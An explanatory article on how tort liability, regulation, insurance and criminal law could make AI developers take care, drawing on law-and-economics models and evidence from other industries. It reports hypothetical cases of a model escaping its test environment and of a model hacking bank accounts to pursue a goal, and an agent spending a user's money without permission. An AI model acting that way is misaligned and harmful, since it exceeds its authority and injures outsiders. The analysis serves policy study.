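# Tort law, regulation and other legal tools for AI safety risk

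## What are the legal tools, and when does each one act?

Companies that develop AI can injure people who never agreed to the risk, and the law has several ways to make those companies careful. Under tort law, a person harmed by someone else's conduct can sue for compensation. Under regulation, a legislature or government agency sets rules before any harm occurs, and officials enforce them. Governments can also tax a dangerous activity, pay victims from a fund, prosecute offenders, or require companies to buy insurance. The law combines lawsuits with regulation for civil aviation, nuclear power and driving. The mix for AI is still unsettled, and scholars disagree about what it should include.

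Most of the lawsuits over AI so far are American. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, and judges made much of it case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). A victim can therefore sue an AI company without waiting for an AI statute. The drawback is that the law on the same question can differ from state to state.

### Costs that fall on other people

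A company deciding how much to spend on safety weighs the expense against the losses it expects to suffer itself, such as a damaged reputation or lost customers. It has no financial reason to count harm to strangers unless someone makes it pay for that harm. Economists call such harm a negative externality.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and removes a one-in-ten chance of $50 million in damage to outsiders. On average it prevents $5 million of harm, so society gains by having it. A company that will never pay for the damage saves $1 million by leaving it out. If a court would make the company pay for the damage, the company gains from the safeguard too. A rule that requires the safeguard, or a tax that falls more heavily on companies without it, also leads the company to install it.

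Customers are a partial exception. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) points out that if customers understood a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a dangerous one, so the developer would lose revenue even without a lawsuit. But few chatbot users understand the risks that well, and the victim of a cyberattack may not be a customer.

AI development also produces benefits that developers aren't paid for. A law that made them pay for all the harm they cause to others, without crediting them for these benefits, could discourage useful work. Much of the disagreement over how strictly developers should be held liable stems from this concern.

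### One computer worm, before and after

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe three hypothetical accidents involving frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In one, involving intentional misuse, a company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might abuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses the model to build a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, and the worm causes millions of dollars of damage. The culprit could not have done this without the model, or with a properly safeguarded one.

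Before the release, the law acts almost entirely through the legislature and its agencies. A safety standard could require the company to test whether the model can write such worms and to add safeguards if it can. A licensing regime would go further by requiring the company to get permission before releasing the model at all. Nobody can bring an ordinary suit for damages yet, because nobody has suffered an injury, but fear of a future suit may already affect what the company does.

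If the company skips a required test, officials can act even though no worm exists. Depending on the statute, they can fine the company, ask a court for an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) or, in very serious cases, prosecute.

Once the worm has spread, the owners of the ruined machines can sue the developer and the worm's author. Prosecutors can also charge the author with a crime. But the author may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, in which case the developer is the defendant worth suing.

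In the case of careless development, the harm occurs before release. The company's own researchers, while assessing what a model can do, prompt it to create a worm. The worm exploits a weakness in the containment measures, escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. A test or licence tied to release would come too late, because the company has released nothing. To prevent this accident, a regulator would need authority over training and internal testing. The owners of the damaged machines could still sue afterwards, and no criminal's intervening act would complicate their claim.

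In the case of autonomous misbehaviour, a user gives the developer's released model an innocent-sounding goal, such as making money, and the model pursues it by hacking into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this, though the developer could arguably have foreseen it. A regulator could have required tests for such behaviour before release, and could punish a developer that skipped them. The account holders could sue the developer afterwards. Prosecution would be harder, because serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind and no human involved had one.

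Van der Merwe and colleagues think the developer would plausibly be liable under existing tort law in all three cases if it had failed to take due care. They add that, at the time of their paper, courts had decided little or nothing about general-purpose models.

### What a victim has to prove

The ordinary claim would be for negligence, which makes a developer liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, regards negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The plaintiff (the person suing) must establish that the developer owed a duty, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an injury.

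Everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably endanger, but the duty is much narrower for purely financial loss and emotional distress. Ramakrishnan gives two examples. In one, an AI sales agent malfunctions because of its developer's negligence and defrauds a consumer. In the other, a carelessly released model holds sexualised conversations with a child, who suffers severe distress. Under current negligence doctrine, neither victim could recover from the developer, because the developer owed them no relevant duty. The account holders in the hacking case might be unable to recover for the same reason, since they lost only money. That possibility is in tension with the 2024 article, which Ramakrishnan co-wrote and which reads the case more hopefully.

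A breach is a failure to take the precautions a reasonably prudent person would have. Courts consider how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the harm could be and how burdensome the safeguards would have been, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains. If the developer violated a safety statute meant to prevent this sort of harm, a court will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Departing from industry standards also counts heavily against a defendant. Obeying every rule helps the defence, but by default it does not prove that the developer took reasonable care.

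Causation has two parts. First, the injury would not have happened but for the breach. This can be hard to show when a developer, a company that adapted the model and a user all contributed. The victim may also never learn that AI was involved, for example when a thief uses a model to steal their bank password. Second, the connection between the breach and the injury must be direct enough that holding the defendant responsible seems right as a matter of policy, which lawyers call proximate cause. In practice, this mostly depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury.

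When a third party misuses a model, the main dispute is likely to be over foreseeability. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies would struggle to make that argument because they have publicly acknowledged that people may misuse their models. But foreseeability is a flexible concept, and courts sometimes use it to reject liability they find unfair. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could divide over AI as they have over guns.

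A plaintiff who proves all of this receives compensatory damages, which is money to cover the loss. If a careless defendant destroys $3,000 worth of property, the owner can recover $3,000. Compensatory damages can also cover pain and suffering, which is harder to value in money. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but reserve them for particularly egregious conduct. Constitutions and statutes can limit both kinds of damages.

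### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour owes you compensation even after taking reasonable precautions, because keeping a tiger is an abnormally dangerous activity, one that is uncommon and puts others at great risk even when done carefully. Courts could conceivably add frontier AI development to that category, but they are reluctant to enlarge it, and they usually don't apply it to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left the manufacturer's hands. A worm that escapes from a laboratory would therefore fit the doctrine better than one that a customer builds with a released model.

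Product liability is the branch of tort law that covers harm from defective products. The plaintiff generally must show that a commercial seller sold a product with a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service calls this a form of strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it more accurate to call it a mixture of strict liability and a standard close to negligence, in proportions that vary by state.

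Whether product liability covers AI depends first on whether software is a "product". Many American courts have historically held that it is not, because they considered it a service or a vehicle for ideas, but that has begun to change. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which involved a chatbot that speaks as invented characters, a federal district court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about defects such as its alleged lack of age checks. The court dismissed the parts of the product claim that rested on what the chatbot had expressed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) recounts. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

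Even a settled "yes" would leave gaps, because product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution. It would not cover the escaped worm in the careless-development case, where the company had sold nothing.

Tort law can also hold one party liable for another's wrong. For example, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) suggests that courts could plausibly extend this vicarious liability to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Courts would then have to decide whether to treat the designer or the user as the employer.

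### What officials can do

An agency has the powers a legislature gives it, which may include setting safety standards, demanding information, inspecting companies, granting or refusing licences and penalising violations. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, approved AI-enabled ones as early as 1995. But a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the agency's authority even when people use it for medical advice.

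No American agency has comparable control over frontier models. On 2 June, President Trump set up a scheme for early government access to models (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Developers may give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and officials gain no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), so the scheme is not a licence. Some bills in Congress would make testing before deployment compulsory (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The administration still prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised in September when the White House announced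 an accord with the industry (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

The states have gone further. California and New York require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. Every state also has a consumer-protection statute against deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can enforce that statute without waiting for an injured customer to sue.

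Congress could override much of this through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, sometimes including tort law. It could also enact a liability shield, which protects companies from some or all lawsuits. For example, under Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal statute, websites generally are not liable for what their users post. A shield can be conditional, protecting only companies that meet specified safety standards.

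### Insurance, taxes, funds and criminal law

An insurance mandate requires a company to carry insurance for the harm it may cause. It can influence the company before an accident, if the insurer charges careless clients more, and it provides money for victims afterwards. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up such a system for American civilian nuclear power.

A corrective tax charges a company in advance for the harm its activity is expected to cause, whether or not an accident follows. Someone has to estimate that harm, which is difficult for a new AI model.

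A no-fault compensation fund pays victims without making them prove that anyone was careless, and can compensate them quickly. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this the "net", alongside the "stick" of tort liability and the "carrot" of immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices. How much the fund encourages care depends on who pays into it and whether riskier companies pay more.

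Criminal law punishes offenders with fines or prison, and the state, not the victim, brings the case. It can apply after a catastrophe, or before anyone is hurt if the legislature has made it a crime to break a safety rule. Crashes involving Uber's and Tesla's automated cars have already led to both criminal and civil cases.

### Everyday harm and catastrophe

Most recorded AI harms are of a size that courts routinely handle. Haykel describes an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Moffatt won his case against the airline in a Canadian tribunal. The lawsuits over suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged involve far graver injuries, but the plaintiffs can still be identified and the largest developers could pay the damages. Some harms are too small to justify the cost of suing, as when OpenAI's agent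 Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission.

A catastrophe also strains the tort system, because the damages from an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people could exceed everything the developer owns. The developer would then be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court would award. Shareholders of a company worth $50 billion can lose $50 billion at most, so in purely financial terms a $1 trillion disaster threatens them no more than a $50 billion one. In the worm cases, the damages may or may not exceed what the developer can pay, depending on how far the worm spreads and what it destroys.

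A harm's type, as well as its size, can put it outside what a damages award can compensate. AI-driven interference in an election may harm a whole society without causing any one person the physical injury or property damage that tort claims are usually based on. A regulator could still require developers to take precautions against it.

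## What does economic theory say about choosing between lawsuits and rules?

Economists treat lawsuits and safety rules as two ways of getting companies to spend the right amount on preventing accidents. The right amount minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. On this view, a company should keep adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the expected harm it prevents.

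*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine whether lawsuits or rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

### The four determinants

Differences in knowledge usually favour lawsuits over rules, because the person creating a risk usually knows more about it than a regulator does. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. No official could know as much as he does about that tree and that garage. The threat of a lawsuit leaves the decision to him but makes him take the neighbour's possible loss into account. A regulator who knows less will demand too much care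 from some people and too little from others.

There are exceptions. Everyone knows that driving fast past a school is dangerous, and officials can easily find out how to pasteurise milk. Judging whether a chemical causes cancer takes medical expertise that an agency may have but a company may lack.

The advantage also depends on the kind of liability. Shavell points out in a survey of accident law that under strict liability, a court needs to know only how much harm the defendant caused. Under negligence, it must also work out how much care would have been best and how much the defendant took. A court deciding whether an AI developer tested its model properly therefore needs much of the technical knowledge that a regulator would need, though it has an actual accident to study.

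Regulation has an advantage over lawsuits when whoever causes an accident may be unable to pay for the harm. A hotel fire or a dam collapse can easily cost more than the owner has, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit. A safety rule avoids this problem because officials can enforce it before an accident, with a fine the owner can afford.

A low chance of being sued also favours regulation. Victims may not know who hurt them. Lung cancer, for example, could come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. The harm may also appear only after many years, or be spread across so many people that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile.

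Lawsuits cost less to administer than rules, because courts have work to do only when someone has suffered harm, whereas inspectors have to visit safe and unsafe companies alike.

Shavell thinks American law roughly follows this logic. Everyday accidents are left mostly to tort law, while hazards to health and the environment, which can ruin a company or are hard to trace, are heavily regulated. He acknowledges that interest groups also influence which activities legislatures regulate.

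### A $30 million precaution

Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm falls from $100 million to $20 million. This $80 million benefit to society exceeds the cost, so the developer ought to take the precaution. It will do so if it would have to pay for all the harm from an accident.

Now suppose the developer has only $2 billion in assets. It can't lose more than that, so cutting the chance of an accident by 0.8 percentage points saves it only $16 million. It therefore skips the precaution, an outcome known as the judgment-proof problem.

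A developer with plenty of money may skip the precaution too. If there is only a 25% chance that a court would hold it liable for the accident, perhaps because victims would struggle to prove the cause, the precaution saves it a quarter of $80 million, or $20 million, which is still less than the $30 million the precaution costs.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the developer pays for the accident even if it took the precaution. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that the problem is milder under negligence, because a careful company owes nothing. If courts treat this precaution as part of reasonable care, taking it eliminates the developer's expected liability. The saving then rises to $20 million for the developer with $2 billion and to $25 million for the rich developer with a 25% chance of liability.

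Both companies would still skip the precaution, but a somewhat wealthier one might take it. A developer that is certain to be held liable needs $3.75 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself under strict liability, but only $3 billion under negligence.

A regulator could get the same precaution from either developer. If it always checks, any fine above $30 million makes compliance cheaper. If it checks only one time in ten, the fine has to exceed $300 million, which even the developer with $2 billion can pay. Courts could also restore some of the lost incentive before a catastrophe, for instance by awarding punitive damages after near misses.

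The developer has little reason to buy full insurance. It has $2 billion in assets and could owe $10 billion, so four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Insurance also might not make the developer more careful. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear power company whose insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, so the company has less reason to train them once it is insured.

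The judgment-proof problem also affects which projects go ahead. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because the company can lose no more than its $100 million. If it had to take the full risk into account, even a well-run plant might not be worth building.

### Why the best policy may use both

Shavell's 1983 paper turns the argument into a model. Each firm spends an amount *x* on care. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, and an accident would cause harm *h*. Ideally, each firm would choose the *x* that minimises

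*x + p(x)h*.

The firms differ in how much harm, *h*, they could cause. Each firm knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across firms.

Under liability alone, a firm instead minimises

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*,

where *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident, *y* is the firm's assets, and *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If *q* is below 1, or the harm exceeds the assets, the firm takes too little care. But more dangerous firms still take more care than less dangerous ones, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets.

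Under regulation alone, every firm must meet the same standard, because the regulator can't tell how dangerous each one is. Its best option is to require the level of care that would suit a firm of average danger. Firms that are safer than average then spend too much on care, and firms that are more dangerous spend too little.

If the law uses both lawsuits and rules, a firm takes the level of care that the rules require or the level that the threat of lawsuits makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. The regulator can therefore lower the standard. This saves the safest firms money, and the most dangerous firms don't take less care, because the threat of lawsuits already led them to do more than the standard required.

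Shavell works through an example in which firms are equally likely to cause any amount of harm between $10,000 and $100,000. If regulation is the only tool, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. The best standard alongside liability depends on how strong the threat of a lawsuit is:

| Firms' assets | Chance of being sued | Better tool if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that the standard affects |
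|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the last row, fear of lawsuits is so weak that no firm does more than the standard requires. Liability adds nothing, and the regulator should not lower the standard at all. So combining liability and regulation is not always best in the model, and the model does not justify a lax rule where companies could pay for only a small part of the harm. At the other extreme, if every firm could pay in full and would certainly be sued, liability alone would be best.

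The model assumes that regulators apply a uniform standard to all firms. This is realistic for thousands of small firms but fits frontier AI badly, because there are few frontier developers and an agency could examine each one and adjust its requirements. Tailoring requirements this way would reduce the main weakness of regulation in the model.

### When companies can pay and victims do sue

Liability can also go wrong even when companies have enough money to pay damages and victims always sue. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) studies negligence when a company doesn't know in advance how much care a court will consider reasonable.

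In their model, taking more care helps the company in two ways. It reduces the expected harm, which matters to the company only if a court would make it pay. It also raises the chance that the court will find the company careful enough to owe nothing.

If the legal standard is only slightly uncertain, this second benefit can make companies too careful. A wealthy developer that has already adopted the $30 million precaution still faces a 0.2% chance of a $10 billion accident, or $20 million in expected harm. If there is a 50% chance that a court would require it to spend $31 million, spending the extra $1 million removes $10 million in expected damages, so the developer will spend it even if it does nothing for safety.

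If the standard is very uncertain, the company instead takes too little care. A little more care hardly changes its chance of being held liable, and because it may escape liability even if it is careless, it counts only part of the harm that extra care would prevent.

The working-paper version, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives car accidents as an example of small uncertainty, because courts have long experience with them. Its example of great uncertainty is a new technology such as genetic engineering. Frontier AI currently looks much more like genetic engineering, because courts have barely begun to decide what a careful developer does.

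A minimum safety standard helps in that situation if the company was taking too little care. The company knows that no court will accept less than the minimum, and in the model this always leads it to take more care. If it was already taking too much, the extra care is wasted. As in Shavell's model, the best minimum is lower than the level of care society wants, because the threat of lawsuits pushes companies above the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later found that the argument needs one further assumption, which they describe as mild.

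As courts decide more AI cases, their standard should become easier to predict. A permanent rule setting a minimum level of precaution, though useful at first, could then encourage excessive precautions.

Another difficulty arises when either of two parties could prevent an accident. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the example of two barges on a collision course, where only one needs to turn. Ideally, the barge that can turn at lower cost should turn. But if neither crew knows the other's costs, neither can predict whom a court would blame. Each crew also knows that if the other turns, there will be no accident and no lawsuit. Both are therefore tempted to leave it to the other, and together they take too little care.

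Fines avoid this problem because each party pays for its own violation, whether or not there is an accident. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa admit that they are comparing liability with an ideal regulator that no industry has captured. Still, the problem could easily arise with AI. A developer and a company that builds a product on its model may both be able to block a dangerous use, without either knowing what it would cost the other.

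### The cost of checking

Shavell (2011) later returned to the fourth determinant in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Suppose a restaurant fire does $100,000 of harm, a $2,000 sprinkler system cuts the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, and checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500.

A regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. Under a negligence rule, a court checks a restaurant only after a fire. Restaurants still install the sprinklers, because without them they would face an expected bill of $4,000. Only 1% of them then have fires, so checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant.

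Random inspections narrow the gap. If the fine for having no sprinklers is $100,000, the regulator needs to inspect only 2% of restaurants, at an average cost of $10 each. Negligence is still cheaper, because sprinklers reduce the number of fires that courts have to examine but not the number of inspections needed to make restaurants install them.

Shavell concludes that courts can look at conduct in more detail than regulators can. A court investigating a restaurant fire will usually consider many things that the fire code doesn't mention.

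The argument depends on a court's inquiry costing about as much as an inspection. In the example, negligence loses its advantage over random inspections once an inquiry costs more than $1,000, and lawsuits are often expensive. On the other hand, if the regulator could fine restaurants at most $10,000, it would have to inspect 20% of them, and its average cost would rise to $100.

Enforcement costs matter less when the possible harm is huge. The $30 million precaution in the earlier example produces a net gain of $50 million, so society could spend almost that much on checking one developer and still gain. Shavell also accepts that regulation may be preferable where companies can't pay or causation is hard to prove, and expects society will generally need both lawsuits and regulation.

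### What the models leave out

In most of these models, a company that takes extra care loses only what the care costs. A company in a race can also lose customers to a faster rival. Suppose the $30 million precaution delays a model's release and $60 million of profit goes to a competitor. The developer then loses $90 million by taking the precaution, but would save only $80 million even if it had to pay for every accident in full. Society still gains from the precaution, because most of the developer's loss is profit that moved to another company.

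A rule that delays every developer equally removes this disadvantage, provided it also covers foreign competitors. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) attributes frontier developers' low spending on safety to the judgment-proof problem, the race between companies, and the slowness of regulation. The models also omit this slowness, since they compare liability with a regulator that already has a sensible standard in place.

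The models also treat harm as a sum of money, but money can't compensate someone who has died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when compensation is only partial, as with death or serious injury, relying on negligence alone is inefficient and combining it with regulation may be best. A disaster from which a society never recovers is a more extreme case, because there might be no court left to award compensation. The usual models can represent such a disaster only as a very large *h*, and their results then depend heavily on the number chosen.

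One argument against making developers pay for all the harm they cause is that their work also benefits outsiders, and full liability could discourage useful work. Unpredictable courts make this worse. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of being sued discourages useful activity. They suggest that society may do better by studying the dangers beforehand and setting safety standards. Companies that comply would then face reduced liability, or in some situations none.

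The assumption that matters most for AI may be that companies understand their own risks, because liability can influence a company's precautions only through the harm the company expects. Suppose the developer in the earlier example thinks the chance of an accident is 0.3% when it is really 1%, and the precaution would still cut that chance by four-fifths. The developer expects the precaution to save $24 million and decides against it, even though the developer can pay for the accident and will certainly be sued.

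Shavell extends the 1983 model to the case where the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms don't. If the firms underestimate the harm, the best standard rises, from $70 to $81 in one version of the example. If they overestimate it, the best standard can fall to zero, because fear of lawsuits already makes them careful enough. The extension assumes that the regulator can't tell the firms what it knows, perhaps because the information is too technical. Where it can, publishing the evidence might partly replace a rule.

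Competition can make misjudgment worse even if developers estimate the danger correctly on average. The developer that goes ahead with a risky model is likely to be the one that has most underestimated the danger. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the prize is worth.

In a hypothetical example, five developers are each deciding whether to release a similar model. A release would earn $50 million but carries a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident, so the expected harm is $100 million and nobody should go ahead. The developers estimate the chance at 0.2%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.4% and 1.8%, which averages to the correct 1%. But the most optimistic developer expects to pay only $20 million in damages, so it releases the model while the other four hold back. Adding more developers makes it more likely that at least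 one will be this optimistic.

Expert opinions about AI risk vary widely. Oxford Law Blogs cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or higher.

How much the winner's curse matters depends partly on what one thinks the main problem is. Weil argues that it is harm to outsiders that developers don't pay for. Liability addresses that directly, so Weil gives it a leading role and rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. But the optimistic developer in the example already expects to pay for all the harm it causes. It underestimates the risk, and making it liable for a larger share of the harm wouldn't correct that.

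A sensible developer that notices its four rivals holding back might wonder what they know, but in a race it might instead see a chance to get ahead. A regulator could collect all five estimates and make one decision for everyone, so the most optimistic company would no longer decide for the rest. This helps only if the regulator's judgment is reasonably good, since a mistaken approval would apply to all five developers. The regulator would also depend on what developers choose to investigate and report, and Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage both.

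## How well have lawsuits and regulation worked in other dangerous industries?

Economic models can show that a lawsuit or a rule should make companies more careful, but not by how much. Researchers have tried to measure the effect in industries with longer records than AI, such as small aircraft, chemicals and medical devices. This is hard because legislatures don't change the law at random. For example, a state with many chemical spills is more likely to toughen its liability law, and the tougher law can then look like the cause of the spills.

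### Do lawsuits make products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that for many mass-market products, letting injured customers sue the manufacturer probably costs more than it is worth. A manufacturer whose product hurts people loses sales once the news spreads, and many products must also meet government safety standards. The safety benefit of lawsuits is only what they add to these pressures. Many victims also have insurance, so damages partly duplicate what they would receive anyway. For every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs.

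Their evidence comes mainly from three industries in which lawsuits surged. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than it had in earlier years. Suits against makers of a childhood vaccine for diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, and the vaccine stayed essentially the same. The researcher John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on car deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five specific safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tank. In each case, other pressures would eventually have produced the improvements, though lawsuits may have hastened some of them.

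These studies mostly follow one industry over time, so another change could have hidden an effect of the lawsuits. They also measure the effect of increasing liability, which may differ from the effect of removing it. Car and aircraft makers faced negligence suits before the surge, and may already have taken the precautions those suits made worthwhile.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, called the evidence "surprisingly scant" and doubted that any body of law could meet a demand for this kind of statistical proof. They noted that Polinsky and Shavell's argument extends even to ordinary negligence claims by customers. Applied literally, it would leave those customers with fewer grounds for suing than English law gave them in 1842. (Polinsky and Shavell said they were not calling for immediate legal change.) Goldberg and Zipursky also thought the pair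 trusted markets and regulators too much.

Their deeper objection is that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold the manufacturer accountable. Polinsky and Shavell had left fairness out of their analysis, as economists usually do. Accident statistics can't settle the disagreement about fairness. Neither side has much evidence about safety, so the conclusion there depends largely on which side has to prove its case.

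Even if Polinsky and Shavell are right, their argument covers only part of the AI problem. The argument is strongest where both market pressure and regulation are strong. Chatbots have a mass market and the press reports their failures, but no American agency supervises them as closely as the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aircraft. The argument is also about harm to customers. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers can't punish the company by buying from someone else. The victims of an AI-built computer worm would be in the same position.

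### When aircraft owners lost the right to sue

In 1994 Congress barred most product-liability suits against makers of small aircraft once a plane was more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cutoff to study how the right to sue affects the behavior of potential plaintiffs. A manufacturer can do little to change a plane it built 18 years ago, so if accidents become rarer when the right to sue ends, the likely reason is that owners and pilots are behaving differently.

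Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. In a typical year a plane had a 0.74% chance of an accident, and losing the right to sue reduced that chance by about 11%. Planes that turned 18 after the law passed showed almost the same decline. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no effect, as expected if the real law was responsible. Owners of planes exempt from lawsuits flew them less at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The version of the study published later found a 13.6% fall in accidents, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

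The result is less certain in a narrower comparison between planes aged 17 and 19, where the estimated decline was about 15% but was not statistically significant.

The study shows that victims may take more care when they can't recover damages, even when their own lives are already at stake. That could matter for a business that gives an AI agent access to its own bank accounts, but it has little bearing on a stranger whose computer the agent attacks. The study can't test whether lawsuits make manufacturers careful, because its design holds the manufacturer's care constant.

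Liability can also affect safety by keeping new products off the market. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimated that soaring liability costs reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. The sales estimate may overstate the effect of liability, since demand for private planes depends on many other things. The argument also depends on new products being safer than old ones. A new AI model may be safer than its predecessor for a distressed teenager to talk to, but more useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

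### Toxic spills and companies that couldn't pay

Chemical spills are a closer match for harm to strangers, because the victims can include neighbours who never bought anything from the polluter. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) compared injuries from spills across American states between 1987 and 1995. In that time, the number of states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40, while the rest relied on negligence.

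Alberini and Austin found that strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries once they accounted for which states were likely to adopt it. In simpler comparisons, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states, and about 40% more even after allowing for lasting differences between states. But states with many past spills and injuries were also the most likely to adopt strict liability. Alberini and Austin therefore used a two-stage model that first predicted which states would adopt strict liability, then related that prediction to injuries.

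This finding calls for caution because its sign depends on the statistical method. The model's first stage uses a state's past spills and injuries to predict its law, but these probably also predict future injuries, so the model may not fully separate the law's effect from the state's history. The study also measures only what state law added to federal law, which already imposed strict liability for the most badly contaminated sites.

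Alberini and Austin also found that in states with strict liability, injuries rose with the number of small manufacturing plants but not with the number of large ones. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of large plants. One would expect this pattern if strict liability led big companies to hand dangerous work to small ones with little to lose.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, had already looked for such a shift for hazards that cause disease long after exposure. That delay gives a company years to move the dangerous work elsewhere. Using data on small firms that entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small firms entered risky industries. This evidence is indirect, since small firms enter an industry for many reasons.

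Alberini and Austin describe a well-known case. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was by then worth $32 and never paid.

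That was a regulator's fine, not a damages award. Regulation avoids the judgment-proof problem only if officials act before the harm is done.

The same shift could happen with AI, though probably not in training the most capable models, because only very rich organisations can afford it. Companies could much more easily move the riskiest applications to a start-up with few assets. A law that held only the company closest to the user liable would encourage this.

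### What workplace inspections achieved

The best evidence on regulation comes from workplace safety inspections assigned at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put employers out of business.

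The researchers had to choose the comparison group themselves because they couldn't tell which workplaces had been in the draw but not picked. The study was therefore not quite a randomised trial, and a Department of Labor review rated its evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

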